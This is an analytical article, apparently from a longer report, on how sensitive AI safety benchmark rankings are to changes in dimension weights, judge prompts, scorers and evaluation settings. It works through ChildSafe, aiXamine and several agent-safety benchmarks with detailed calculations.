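| Privacy protection | 0.1375 | −0.04 | −0.0055 | +0.23 | +0.0316 |
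| Manipulation resistance | 0.15 | +0.02 | +0.0030 | +0.07 | +0.0105 |
| Developmental sensitivity | 0.05 | +0.01 | +0.0005 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Long-term impact | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.0040 |
| Sum (the lead) | | | 0.0135 | | 0.0186 |
| Sum ignoring signs | | | 0.0245 | | 0.1026 |

Dividing a pair's lead by the sum ignoring signs gives the largest relative noise that is certain not to reverse the pair's order. For Gemini and DeepSeek, this limit is 0.0186/0.1026, or about 18%. For GPT-5 and Claude, it is 0.0135/0.0245, or about 55%. For Claude's lead over Gemini, it is 0.0505/0.0805, or about 63%.

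Relative noise of ±10% therefore cannot change the order. In the worst case, it reduces Gemini's lead over DeepSeek by 0.0103, to 0.0084. If Murali and colleagues had run the test that "±10%" suggests, they should have found the same order in all 10,000 trials. Relative noise would have to be about ±42% for the order to stay the same in only 94% of trials.

Rounding weakens this result slightly. Each printed score can be off by up to 0.005. If all 18 scores for Gemini and DeepSeek were off by that much in the direction that lowers the safe limit, the limit would fall from 18% to about 9%, but that is very unlikely. The first version of the paper also gives composites to three decimals, 0.720 for Gemini and 0.698 for DeepSeek, a gap of 0.022, which is larger than the 0.0186 calculated here.

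### Noise of 0.1 on every weight

Absolute noise of 0.1 is a much harsher test. The order is certain to hold only for absolute noise up to about 0.022, again because of Gemini and DeepSeek.

It also makes any weight of 0.05 negative in a quarter of draws. The weights for developmental sensitivity and long-term impact each average 0.05, the smallest weight in the scheme, so both must be 0.05 at every age. Manipulation resistance is also weighted 0.05 for the youngest group. For that group, at least one of these three weights becomes negative in 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of draws, unless the code corrects for it.

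How often the ranking stays the same depends on how the code adds noise to the weights. ChildSafe has a separate set of nine weights for each of four age groups, 36 in all. A tester could draw nine noise values and add the same nine to every age group's weights, or draw a separate value for each of the 36 weights.

If all ages share one noise draw, Gemini's lead over DeepSeek changes by the sum of the nine noise values, each multiplied by the score difference on its dimension. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3 = 0.058. The squared score differences add up to 0.146, so the lead has a standard deviation of 0.058 × √0.146 = 0.022. The lead of 0.0186 is 0.84 standard deviations above zero, so under a normal approximation DeepSeek overtakes Gemini in about 20% of draws. By the same calculation, Claude and Gemini swap places in 1.2% of draws, and GPT-5 and Claude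 in 0.2%. The whole order holds in about 79% of trials.

With separate draws, each model's pooled composite averages over four independent sets of noise, which partly cancel. The standard deviation halves to 0.011, the lead becomes 1.69 standard deviations, and Gemini and DeepSeek swap in 4.6% of trials. The other pairs almost never swap, so the full order holds in about 95% of trials.

| Test | GPT-5 and Claude swap | Claude and Gemini swap | Gemini and DeepSeek swap | Whole order holds |
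|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative noise, ±10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Relative noise, ±50% | 0% | 0% | about 10% | about 90% |
| Absolute noise, ±0.1, one draw for all ages | 0.2% | 1.2% | 20% | 79% |
| Absolute noise, ±0.1, separate draws by age | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4.6% | 95% |
| Flat Dirichlet | 6.3% | 3.9% | 41.4% | about half |

Judging from the numbers, Murali and colleagues probably added fresh noise to each age group's weights, because the reported 94% is close to the result for separate draws. Separate draws would give exactly 94% if the true lead were 0.017 instead of 0.0186, and rounding could easily account for that difference. A single shared draw would give 94% only if the lead were above 0.034, but rounding can raise it to 0.0286 at most.

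The match is less exact if the leads come from the published composites. The order then holds in about 81% of trials with a shared draw and 98% with separate draws. The reported figure is between these two but still much closer to 98%.

The normal approximation makes little difference. Two dimensions, content and privacy, dominate the comparison of Gemini and DeepSeek, so the distribution of the lead is slightly flatter than a normal one. Correcting for this lowers the shared-draw result from 79% to about 78%. Setting negative weights to zero has a similarly small effect.

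#### Which kind of noise is more relevant

People who disagree with a benchmark's weights usually disagree in a consistent direction. A parent who thinks ChildSafe undervalues privacy for seven-year-olds probably thinks the same for ten-year-olds. A shared draw represents that kind of disagreement better than separate draws, which suit someone who thinks the designers made unrelated small mistakes in each age group's weights. The order fails to hold in about one trial in five with a shared draw, compared with one in twenty with separate draws.

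The stability result can take almost any value, depending on how many independent noise values the tester draws in each trial. If a tester drew new noise for every conversation, the noise would nearly cancel out over hundreds of conversations and the ranking would look almost perfectly stable, even though the weights would be just as uncertain. A paper that reports a figure like 94% should include the code, or at least state how many noise values go into each trial.

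### The swaps are at the bottom of the ranking

Swaps between Gemini and DeepSeek make up more than 90% of all swaps with a shared draw and practically all of them with separate draws. GPT-5 stays first in over 99% of trials in both versions of the test.

The 94% is therefore of little use for judging GPT-5's lead. Someone choosing the top model might infer a 6% chance that the weights put the wrong model first, which greatly overstates the risk in this test. The figure might also reassure someone choosing between Gemini and DeepSeek, although those two swap places in a fifth of trials under a shared draw.

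The 0.0135 gap between GPT-5 and Claude is stable, even though it is smaller than Gemini's fragile 0.0186 lead over DeepSeek. GPT-5 and Claude are within 0.05 of each other on every dimension, so moving weight from one dimension to another barely changes the gap between them. DeepSeek is 0.26 ahead of Gemini on content appropriateness and Gemini is 0.23 ahead on privacy, and these two differences nearly cancel in the composite. A modest shift of weight from privacy to content appropriateness is enough to put DeepSeek ahead.

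With the averaged weights, moving about 0.04 of the weight from privacy to content eliminates Gemini's lead. Each 0.01 moved reduces the lead by 0.01 × (0.26 + 0.23) = 0.0049, so the lead of 0.0186 is gone after 0.038. Privacy would then have about 10% of the weight and content about 16%, which few people would call unreasonable.

These results are for the ranking pooled over ages. For the youngest group, the first version of the paper has Claude ahead of GPT-5 even without noise, at 0.807 to 0.805 (it also gives GPT-5's score as 0.738). If the score differences between the two models are about the same at that age as overall, noise of ±0.1 would reverse the 0.002 gap in about a third of draws. A developer of an app for six-year-olds therefore has no good reason to rely on the 94%.

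### Weights far from ChildSafe's own

The noise tests keep the weights fairly near the ones that ChildSafe's designers chose. Under a flat Dirichlet, Claude passes GPT-5 in 6.3% of draws. GPT-5's only deficit is 0.04 on privacy, so the formula for a single deficit gives:

0.04/0.05 × 0.04/0.06 × 0.04/0.09 × 0.04/0.08 × 0.04/0.06 × 0.04/0.05 = 0.063

Gemini trails DeepSeek on four dimensions, so that pair needs a more general method. *The cross-sectional distribution of portfolio returns and applications* (Calès, Chalkis and Emiris, 2021) describes an exact method for calculating what share of all possible investment portfolios would return less than a given amount. A portfolio's asset weights, like dimension weights, are non-negative and sum to 1, so the mathematics is the same. The method uses Varsi's 1973 procedure, which works even when some values are equal and takes under four milliseconds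 for 1,000 assets.

For Gemini and DeepSeek the steps are:

1. List Gemini's leads as y₁ to y₅: 0.11, 0.02, 0.02, 0.23 and 0.07.
2. List its deficits: 0.26 (content), 0.04 (social influence), 0.01 (developmental sensitivity) and 0.08 (long-term impact).
3. Set A₀ = 1 and A₁ to A₅ = 0.
4. For each deficit x in turn, go through k = 1 to 5 and replace Aₖ with (yₖAₖ + xAₖ₋₁)/(yₖ + x), using the value of Aₖ₋₁ that has just been updated.
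5. After the last deficit, read off A₅, which is the share of weightings that put DeepSeek ahead.

After the first deficit, A₅ is 0.253. This would be the flip probability if DeepSeek led on content and tied on the other three dimensions. Social influence raises it to 0.298, developmental sensitivity to 0.310 and long-term impact to 0.414. A normal approximation gives 43%, slightly above the exact 41.4%. With a single deficit, the procedure reduces to the product used for GPT-5 and Claude.

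Long-term impact makes a large difference because a flat draw gives it a ninth of the weight on average, more than twice the 0.05 it has in ChildSafe. Someone who cares about long-term impact as much as any other dimension has little basis for ranking Gemini above DeepSeek.

GPT-5's first place is much more secure. Claude passes it in 6.3% of flat draws, Gemini in 1.8%, and DeepSeek in none, so GPT-5 stays first in at least 100 − 6.3 − 1.8 = 91.9% of them. This strongly supports ranking GPT-5 first if the printed scores are right, but those scores have sampling error. Rounding also affects the result. If Claude's lead on privacy were 0.03 or 0.05 instead of 0.04, Claude would pass GPT-5 in about 3% or 10% of draws.

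#### How much privacy has to matter

A flat draw treats all priorities alike, but a reader usually has particular ones. GPT-5 loses its lead when privacy gets enough weight, and the threshold is easy to find. Leaving privacy out, GPT-5's weighted lead over Claude is 0.0135 + 0.0055 = 0.019, spread over the remaining 0.8625 of the weight. That is an average lead of 0.022. If privacy has a share p and the other dimensions keep their proportions, the two models tie when:

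0.022 × (1 − p) = 0.04 × p

The solution is p ≈ 0.36, so Claude leads once privacy carries about 36% of the weight, around two and a half times its average weight of 0.1375. Noise of ±0.1 can raise that average to at most 0.2375 before rescaling, which is one reason Claude hardly ever came first in the published test.

Rounding also affects this threshold, which would be about 31% with a privacy gap of 0.05 and about 42% with a gap of 0.03. In either case, a parent who puts half the weight on privacy should prefer Claude, and one who puts a quarter on it should prefer GPT-5.

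### Different weights, identical composites

It is not certain which weights produced the published ranking. The weight on emotional safety for the youngest group changed from 0.20 in the first version to 0.25 in the revised one. The first version also mentions a weight of 0.15 on manipulation resistance for adolescents, while the revised one has 0.25 for the oldest group. Yet both versions have the same composites for the top three models (0.777, 0.762 and 0.720). DeepSeek's is 0.698 in one and 0.70 in the other, which may be rounding.

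Changes of this size should be visible in the composite scores. If the other weights in each group shrank proportionally to make room, the extra weight on manipulation resistance would raise GPT-5's composite for the oldest group by about 0.010, because its score of 0.86 on that dimension is well above its composite. The extra weight on emotional safety would lower its composite for the youngest group by about 0.001. GPT-5's average over the four groups should therefore rise by about 0.002, and similar calculations give the same rise for Claude and Gemini. All three averages would then differ in the third decimal place. Changes to other weights may have cancelled this out, but that is unlikely to have happened for three models at once.

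The two versions also describe the data differently. The first describes 300 conversations, scored with keyword libraries and linguistic patterns. The revised version describes 1,200 conversations and an AI judge, GPT-4o, but the printed dimension scores are the same. The preprint's public record lists the two submission dates, 7 October 2025 and 17 January 2026, but has no note on what changed.

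The first version may have described the method inaccurately, and the revision may have corrected the description without any new calculation. Another possibility is that nobody recomputed the composites after the weights changed. Applying the revised weights to the pooled scores gives composites 0.005 to 0.014 higher than the published ones, and rounding explains at most 0.005 of each difference.

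That mismatch is inconclusive because pooling the ages could also cause it, for example if models do worst on emotional safety with the youngest children, for whom it has the most weight. Scores by age and dimension would show how much of the mismatch pooling explains.

The weight test appears only in the revised version. If the composites come from older weights, the 94% and the ranking it is meant to support could be based on different weights. This would probably not affect the order, since the two known changes would widen Gemini's narrow lead over DeepSeek by only about 0.0015. But it does make the exact percentage hard to reproduce. A table of the nine scores for each model and age group (144 numbers) would let readers check the composites. To check the 94%, they would also need the rule for drawing the noise.

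## Which published rankings survive a change of weights

ChildSafe's 94% figure is based on four models and one kind of noise. Other developers have reweighted their own rankings, with results ranging from no change to a different order in every draw.

### aiXamine under six sets of priorities

Deniz and colleagues tested aiXamine's ranking of 121 models with six sets of weights, which they call stakeholder profiles. One profile weights all nine services equally, and the other five represent kinds of deployment. For example, the healthcare profile gives extra weight to hallucination, privacy and safety alignment, and the code assistant profile to code security and resistance to attacks.

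Each profile ranks the 15 models with the highest equal-weight scores from 1 to 15. The table shows eight of them. Some labels leave out part of the model's name: "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude 4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderator | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
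| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

GPT-5 ranks first under three of the six weight profiles, and three other models each rank first under one. The mean Kendall's tau between two profiles is 0.455, so on average 27% of the model pairs change order.

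Agreement between profiles varies widely around that average. In the published ranks, the healthcare and research profiles order only 11 of the 105 model pairs differently (a tau of 0.79), probably because both emphasise privacy and factual accuracy. The code assistant and research profiles order 53 pairs differently, for a tau of −0.01, about what two random orders would give.

GPT-4o moves the most, from first under the research profile to 14th under the code assistant profile. It is strong on privacy but weak on jailbreak robustness. Qwen3.5-27B has the opposite strengths and ranges from fifth to 15th. GPT-5 never falls below third because it has no very low score. Grok 4 ranks lower but is also stable, always placing between tenth and 12th.

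The test may understate how much priorities matter, because it included only the 15 models that scored highest under equal weights. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ranked just below them. It trails the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B by at most 2.5 points on any service, and the larger model scores 78.7 under the code assistant profile. The smaller model would therefore score at least 76.2 under that profile, ahead of six of the 15 models tested.

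Deniz and colleagues describe what each profile emphasizes but don't print the numeric weights, which they call "one reasonable instantiation" of priorities in regulatory and operational guidelines. Readers can't tell whether the healthcare profile gives privacy 20% or 50% of the weight, so they can't easily judge whether a hospital would accept the profile.

#### Random weights

Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of weights from a flat Dirichlet distribution to check that the reordering did not depend on their choice of profiles. Across all the models, the resulting rankings had a mean tau of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking, so about 11% of pairs of models changed order on average.

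The figure of 0.775 suggests much more stability than 0.455, but the two measure different things. The 0.775 figure compares rankings under random weights with the equal-weight ranking, and equal weights sit in the middle of all possible weightings. The 0.455 figure compares the profiles with one another. In the top 15, the equal-weight profile has a mean tau of 0.57 with the other five. The 0.775 figure also includes many pairs of models that are easy to order because their scores are far apart. The top 15 models are within 7 points of each other, while scores in the wider published table go down to 50.9.

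Eight models came first in at least one draw. One of the top four models under equal weights came first in 82% of draws. Applying the exact method for flat weights to the published scores puts Gemini 3 ahead of GPT-5 in 33% of draws, so GPT-5 can come first in at most about two thirds of them.

### Two more stable safety rankings

Many agent-safety benchmarks use a language model as a judge, which reads a record of an agent's actions and a written policy, then decides whether the actions were safe. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ranked four such judges by how consistently they applied a policy. The composite combines three failure rates, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

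- how often a rewording with the same meaning changes a verdict, beyond the changes that occur when the judge simply repeats the task
- how often a changed verdict goes the wrong way when the policy becomes more lenient
- the share of all changed verdicts that came from rewordings with the same meaning in clear-cut cases

GPT-5.4 mini came first in "essentially every draw" of 2,000 sets of weights from a flat Dirichlet distribution. Weng and colleagues say this is because it has the lowest failure rate on all three components, which would mean it dominates the other judges. The published values don't quite support that, because one of GPT-5.4 mini's 123 changed verdicts went the wrong way, a rate of 0.008, while the other three judges made no such error.

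This deficit is small compared with GPT-5.4 mini's leads of 0.025 and 0.13 over the runner-up, Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the formula for a single deficit, Claude's chance of overtaking GPT-5.4 mini is 0.008/0.033 × 0.008/0.138 = 1.4%. Even the sum of all three rivals' chances is less than 3%, so the result is sound, although the explanation is slightly wrong.

The order of the bottom two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, is much less certain because it depends as much on how the analyst handles missing data as on the weights. Gemini often returned replies that the software could not read. Counting these as changed verdicts raises its failure rate for rewordings from 7.6% to 26.6%. Gemini beats DeepSeek in 77% of flat draws with the lower rate, but in only 37% with the higher one.

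*SPQR* (2025) ranks safety methods by how well they keep a model safe after harmless later changes to it. It scores them on safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, with equal weights by default. Doubling the weight on safety did not change the order, and neither did doubling or tripling the weight on robustness. None of these three alternatives gave extra weight to quality or prompt adherence, so the test gives little evidence that the ranking would hold for users who care most about those.

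### Comparisons from outside safety

Researchers have run a wider variety of weight tests on rankings of qualities other than safety. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reweighted the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks of general ability. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) ranks models by how stiff and repetitive their writing is. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scores AI agents on benchmark results, adoption, community sentiment and the health of the surrounding software project. *StoreBench* (2026) tests how well models run an online store.

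| Source | Items and dimensions | Change in weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 models, 6 dimensions | 10,000 flat Dirichlet draws | New leader in 38% of draws, 23 different leaders in all |
| Roongta and colleagues | 18 models, 4 dimensions | 500 draws, each weight between 0.10 and 0.45, then rescaled to sum to 1 | Full order never the same; worst model still worst in 97% of draws, best still best in 58% |
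| Gao and colleagues | 50 agents, 4 dimensions | One weight at a time moved by 10 percentage points | No agent moves more than one place |
| *StoreBench* | 7 models, 3 dimensions | Two alternative weightings | Fifth and sixth swap under one of them |

SlopBench's result is partly due to how Roongta and colleagues ran the test. Their reweighted scores average the writing domains differently from the published score, and this alone changes the ranks of four models. They repeated the comparison with a baseline that averaged the domains the same way as the reweighted scores, and still no draw of weights kept the full order.

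### Why some rankings hold and others don't

Two models are likely to swap when the leader's advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies as the weights change. For Dirichlet weights centred on equality, the standard deviation of the lead is:

√( [(d₁ − d̄)² + … + (dₙ − d̄)²] / (n(c + 1)) )

Here dᵢ is the leader's advantage on dimension i, d̄ is the average advantage, n is the number of dimensions, and c is the concentration, which equals n for a flat Dirichlet. The lead varies little if the leader is ahead by a similar amount on every dimension, and a lot if large advantages on some dimensions offset large deficits on others.

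In ChildSafe, GPT-5's average lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is about 1.6 of these standard deviations under flat weights. In aiXamine, GPT-5 mini's lead over Gemini 3 Flash is only about 0.5. That lead averages 1.2 points and combines a 19.9-point advantage on jailbreak robustness with deficits on four other services. The aiXamine pair therefore swaps in 33% of draws, compared with only 6% for the ChildSafe pair.

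#### Score gaps

StoreBench is the simplest example of how score gaps affect whether a ranking survives. When the weights change, only the fifth and sixth models swap places. Their scores are 0.014 apart under the original weights, while every other adjacent pair is at least 0.03 apart.

SlopBench's worst model, Mistral Large, is also well separated from the rest. It scores 91.2 for repeating the same opening words, and the next worst model scores 72.3. Scores on this dimension span 66.4 points, compared with about 17 on each of the other three, so this dimension strongly affects the overall score even in draws that give it a modest weight. Kimi K2.6 has the best overall score by only 2 points and often loses first place when the weights change.

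#### Correlated dimensions

High correlations between dimensions also limit how much the weights can change a ranking. Two of the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new ranking had a tau of 0.946 with the old one.

The original leader, which ranked only 441st in mathematics, still dropped to fourth place. When scores are correlated, the broad order is more stable than first place, because a large pool usually has several models near the top with somewhat different strengths.

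The correlation can also depend on which models are in the pool. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, across all 4,576 models. In a subset of 188 that favoured well-known models, it was −0.64, largely because the subset had a different mix of model sizes. A ranking that is stable under different weights across a broad pool can therefore still be sensitive to them among the few models a buyer is considering.

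#### Number of models

Adding models to a ranking usually narrows the gaps between neighbours and creates more pairs that can swap. *Whose Gold?* (2026) calculated this effect for a leaderboard that depends on human annotators. Changing the group of annotators typically shifts the difference between two models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points. If the models are evenly spaced over the same range of scores, the chance that at least one changes place is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with 20.

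The same reasoning applies to shifts in rank caused by changing the weights. A developer whose ranking of six models stays the same when the weights change should not expect that to hold once the leaderboard has 50 models.

#### Width of the noise

Sha and Zhao repeated their test with different concentrations. The second column below, calculated from the Dirichlet formula, gives the standard deviation of each weight around its average of 0.167.

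| Total concentration | Typical change in a weight | Draws with a new leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 63% |
| 6 (flat) | 0.14 | 38% |
| 30 | 0.07 | 19% |
| 60 | 0.05 | 12% |

Cutting the typical change in weights to about half or a third of its flat value cuts the share of draws that produce a new leader by about the same factor. With the same models and scores, a developer could report that the leader stays first in 88% of draws or in 37%, depending only on how widely the weights vary.

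AgentPulse's ranking is also stable largely because the weight changes tested were small, with one weight moving by 10 points. The ranking should otherwise be fragile, since it covers 50 agents and its four factors are mostly weakly correlated. Removing a factor has a much larger effect. For the 11 agents with published scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, the correlation between the composite ranking and the SWE-bench ranking rises from 0.03 to 0.57 when the adoption factor is removed.

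Even when "no agent moves more than one place", the top agent can change, which can matter to a buyer. In AgentPulse's coding category, Claude Code leads Cline by 0.602 to 0.585. Using the published factor scores, raising the weight on adoption from 25% to 35% puts Cline ahead by 0.581 to 0.571.

### Do tiers survive?

Developers often conclude from these tests that broad tiers are reliable but the order within a tier isn't. Deniz and colleagues say this about aiXamine. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how much models adapt their style of expression to a prompt, provides good evidence for this. The same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom under every composite rule tried, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. The paper therefore doesn't name a winner.

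The evidence from aiXamine is weaker. Its tau of 0.775 measures agreement over all pairs of models, not whether models stay in the same tier. Top-five overlap is a more direct measure, and on average only 67% of the equal-weight top five remain in the top five under random weights. None of the five alternative weight profiles keeps the same top four, although those four models never fall below seventh of 15.

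aiXamine's scores also offer no obvious place to draw a boundary. No two neighbours in the top 15 are more than 1.2 points apart, so any cut-off would separate models with nearly equal scores. GPT-4o would belong to the top tier for research and the bottom tier for code. Tiers are more convincing when a wide gap separates them, as in StoreBench, where the last model is 0.15 behind the next.

Some rankings survive even when the scores are close. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, changed the scale of its weights in three ways and tripled the weight of one category at a time. GPT-5.4 stayed first throughout, and no model moved more than one place. GPT-5's narrow lead over Claude in ChildSafe also held when the weights changed.

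A useful first guess is that broad tiers survive a change of weights but the order of closely scored models doesn't. However, this is based only on the gaps between total scores. Two models far apart in the ranking can swap places if they have opposite strengths, and two neighbours can keep their order if one is slightly better on nearly every dimension. A stable top and bottom should also be interpreted with some caution, since random scores produce a similar pattern.

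### How wide should the noise be?

Murali and colleagues conclude from their test that GPT-5's lead is "not an artifact of specific hyperparameter choices". This is a fair answer to one common complaint about weights. If a critic asks why privacy has a weight of 15% rather than 12%, showing that 12% gives the same order is enough.

Defenders of modest noise can also argue that very wide tests include priorities that nobody holds. Baweja acknowledges that flat draws include weightings that put nearly all the weight on one category, and describes the draws as a broad space rather than a set that experts have endorsed. The designers of a children's safety benchmark needn't worry much if their ranking reverses when educational impact gets 70% of the weight.

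But people who disagree about priorities often choose weights that differ by much more than a few percentage points, so adding modest noise to one group's weights can miss their disagreement completely. In aiXamine, relative noise of up to about 20% around equal weights can't reverse the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Their order would therefore never change in a test with ±10% noise, yet Gemini leads under the customer chatbot profile. A moderate shift in weights is enough for the two models to tie, with the four services on which Gemini is ahead getting 55% of the total weight instead of the 44% they get under equal weights.

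*The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) gives an example with two dimensions. Three candidates keep the same order when the first dimension has a weight of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, but the top two swap at 0.8. A test that varies the first weight by at most 0.1 from 0.6 correctly finds a stable order, but this doesn't help someone who would choose 0.8.

The random weights can be made to represent actual users, which helps decide how widely they should vary. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) treats each random set of weights as one member of a hiring panel, who votes for the model with the highest weighted score. The Dirichlet's settings are chosen to reflect which dimensions the users care about and how sure they are. In a comparison of eight older models on eight dimensions, Llama 2 won with equal weights or an emphasis on avoiding toxic language, while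 GPT-4 won with an emphasis on robustness.

This approach depends on knowing what users want. Steinle chose the example preferences, and Deniz and colleagues derived their profiles from guidelines, so neither test shows how real buyers' priorities vary. Weng and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead choose the weights that best predict an independent measure of reliability, such as the errors experts find in a judge's verdicts. This could narrow the range of defensible weights for a particular use, though they expect different uses to need different weights.

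Testing a ranking with small random changes to its weights seems sufficient when it serves one purpose and its users mostly agree on priorities. A general claim that one model is safer than another needs a wider range of weights, because hospitals, schools and software companies will all read it and their priorities may differ. Developers could report results for several ranges, as Sha and Zhao did, and also for named profiles with their numeric weights. Readers could then find the profile closest to their own priorities.

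Tests over a wide range of weights can also rule models out. Steinle found that about half of the models that no other model dominated never came first in 100 million draws. Suppose three models score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4) on two dimensions. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but one of them always has a weighted average of at least 0.5, so the third never wins. A buyer who relies on weighted averages can discard the third model whatever the weights, but a buyer who requires at least 0.3 on both dimensions would have to choose it.

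## Changes in benchmark, judge and test settings that also reorder models

A weight perturbation test keeps the dimension scores fixed, so it cannot test the choices that produced them, such as the prompts, the model settings and the judge that grades the replies. In ChildSafe, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.0186 with the averaged weights, and privacy has a weight of 0.1375. The two models would tie if a different judge narrowed Gemini's privacy lead by 0.0186/0.1375 = 0.135.

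### The wording of the judge's instructions

A judge's instructions can change the gap between two models by more than that. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 12 judge prompts to grade six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. The prompts shared one definition of harm but differed in phrasing, in whether the judge assessed a reply claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave the judge the role of an expert.

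When the same replies were scored with different judge prompts, DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%. The gap between the two models therefore varied from about 10 to 32 percentage points. Changing only the phrasing of the judge prompt moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points. The harmful rate varied by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests but did not vary for harassment requests.

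The ranking changed much less than the rates. The mean Kendall's tau between two prompts was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), or a little under one reversed pair out of 15. In the published rates, the only clear swaps are Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Kimi K2.5. Claude was also the judge, so the test is worth repeating with a judge from outside the ranking.

DeepSeek was the least safe model under all 12 prompts. The paper describes the safest model, MiniMax M2, as equally stable, but its table contradicts this. When the author resampled the 400 requests, MiniMax and GPT-4.1 changed order between prompts in 51.5% of the samples. In the original data, MiniMax does at least as well as GPT-4.1 under every prompt. MiniMax therefore keeps first place when the judge's instructions are reworded, but its rank may depend on which requests the benchmark contains.

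In a second experiment that also varied the judge model, mean tau fell to 0.74. The three judge models used different prompts, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the wording. Neither experiment shows which judge is right, because neither included human labels.

### Prompts and scorers from different benchmarks

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* covers five benchmarks that take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold for calling a reply unsafe. The researchers ran 13 open-weight models on all five prompt sets and graded every reply with all five scorers.

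The scorers disagreed widely. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer marked 97% of replies to its own prompts unsafe, while the other four marked about 12% to 45% of the same replies unsafe. A scorer that marks nearly every reply unsafe can't separate models, so the researchers left it out of the rankings.

Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, but the researchers call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small.

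WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, spanned nine rank positions across the combinations of prompts and scorers. Two other models, fine-tuned for medicine and finance, spanned six each. A developer could therefore make such a model look fairly safe or fairly unsafe by choosing a different benchmark, even though all five are presented as measures of harmfulness.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. When the researchers ranked the models on fraud alone, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, compared with 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Two composites could give privacy the same weight and still rank models differently, because their privacy tests measure different things.

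### Prompt templates, decoding and answer scoring

Even with one benchmark, an evaluator has to choose several technical settings. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, varied four of them:

- the template that presents each question
- decoding, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, three or five)
- whether to grade the answer a model writes, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers

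They tested three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. For each pair of models, they calculated the share of settings that gave the less common order. This share can't exceed 50%. The table shows the highest share for any pair and how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Combinations of settings | Highest share with the less common order | Orders that occurred |
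|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common misconceptions | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

An evaluator could produce any of the six possible orders of the three models on XSTest by choosing the settings. With more conventional settings, which exclude the step-by-step reasoning template and the most random decoding, five orders are still possible on XSTest, and the highest share on TruthfulQA falls to 40.7%.

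The choice between written answers and probabilities explains part of the instability on TruthfulQA. All 12 combinations that used probabilities ranked the models in the same order. With written answers, up to 36.1% of combinations differed from the more common order.

Li and colleagues chose the settings by hand, so 47.9% isn't the probability that a typical evaluator would get the less common order. They also used small models, which they compressed to run on consumer hardware, so larger models might behave differently.

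### Benchmarks for agents

Results differ much more between benchmarks for AI agents, probably because these benchmarks test different behaviours. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. InjecAgent tests whether it follows instructions an attacker has hidden in, say, an email. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work.

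Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent, and last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. In the published scores, 90 of the 153 pairs of models are in opposite order on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, 58 are in the same order, and five are tied, which gives a Kendall's tau of about −0.21.

The scoring rule can also rank some models below a program that gives every record the same answer. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.690, higher than that of five of the 21 models with valid results.

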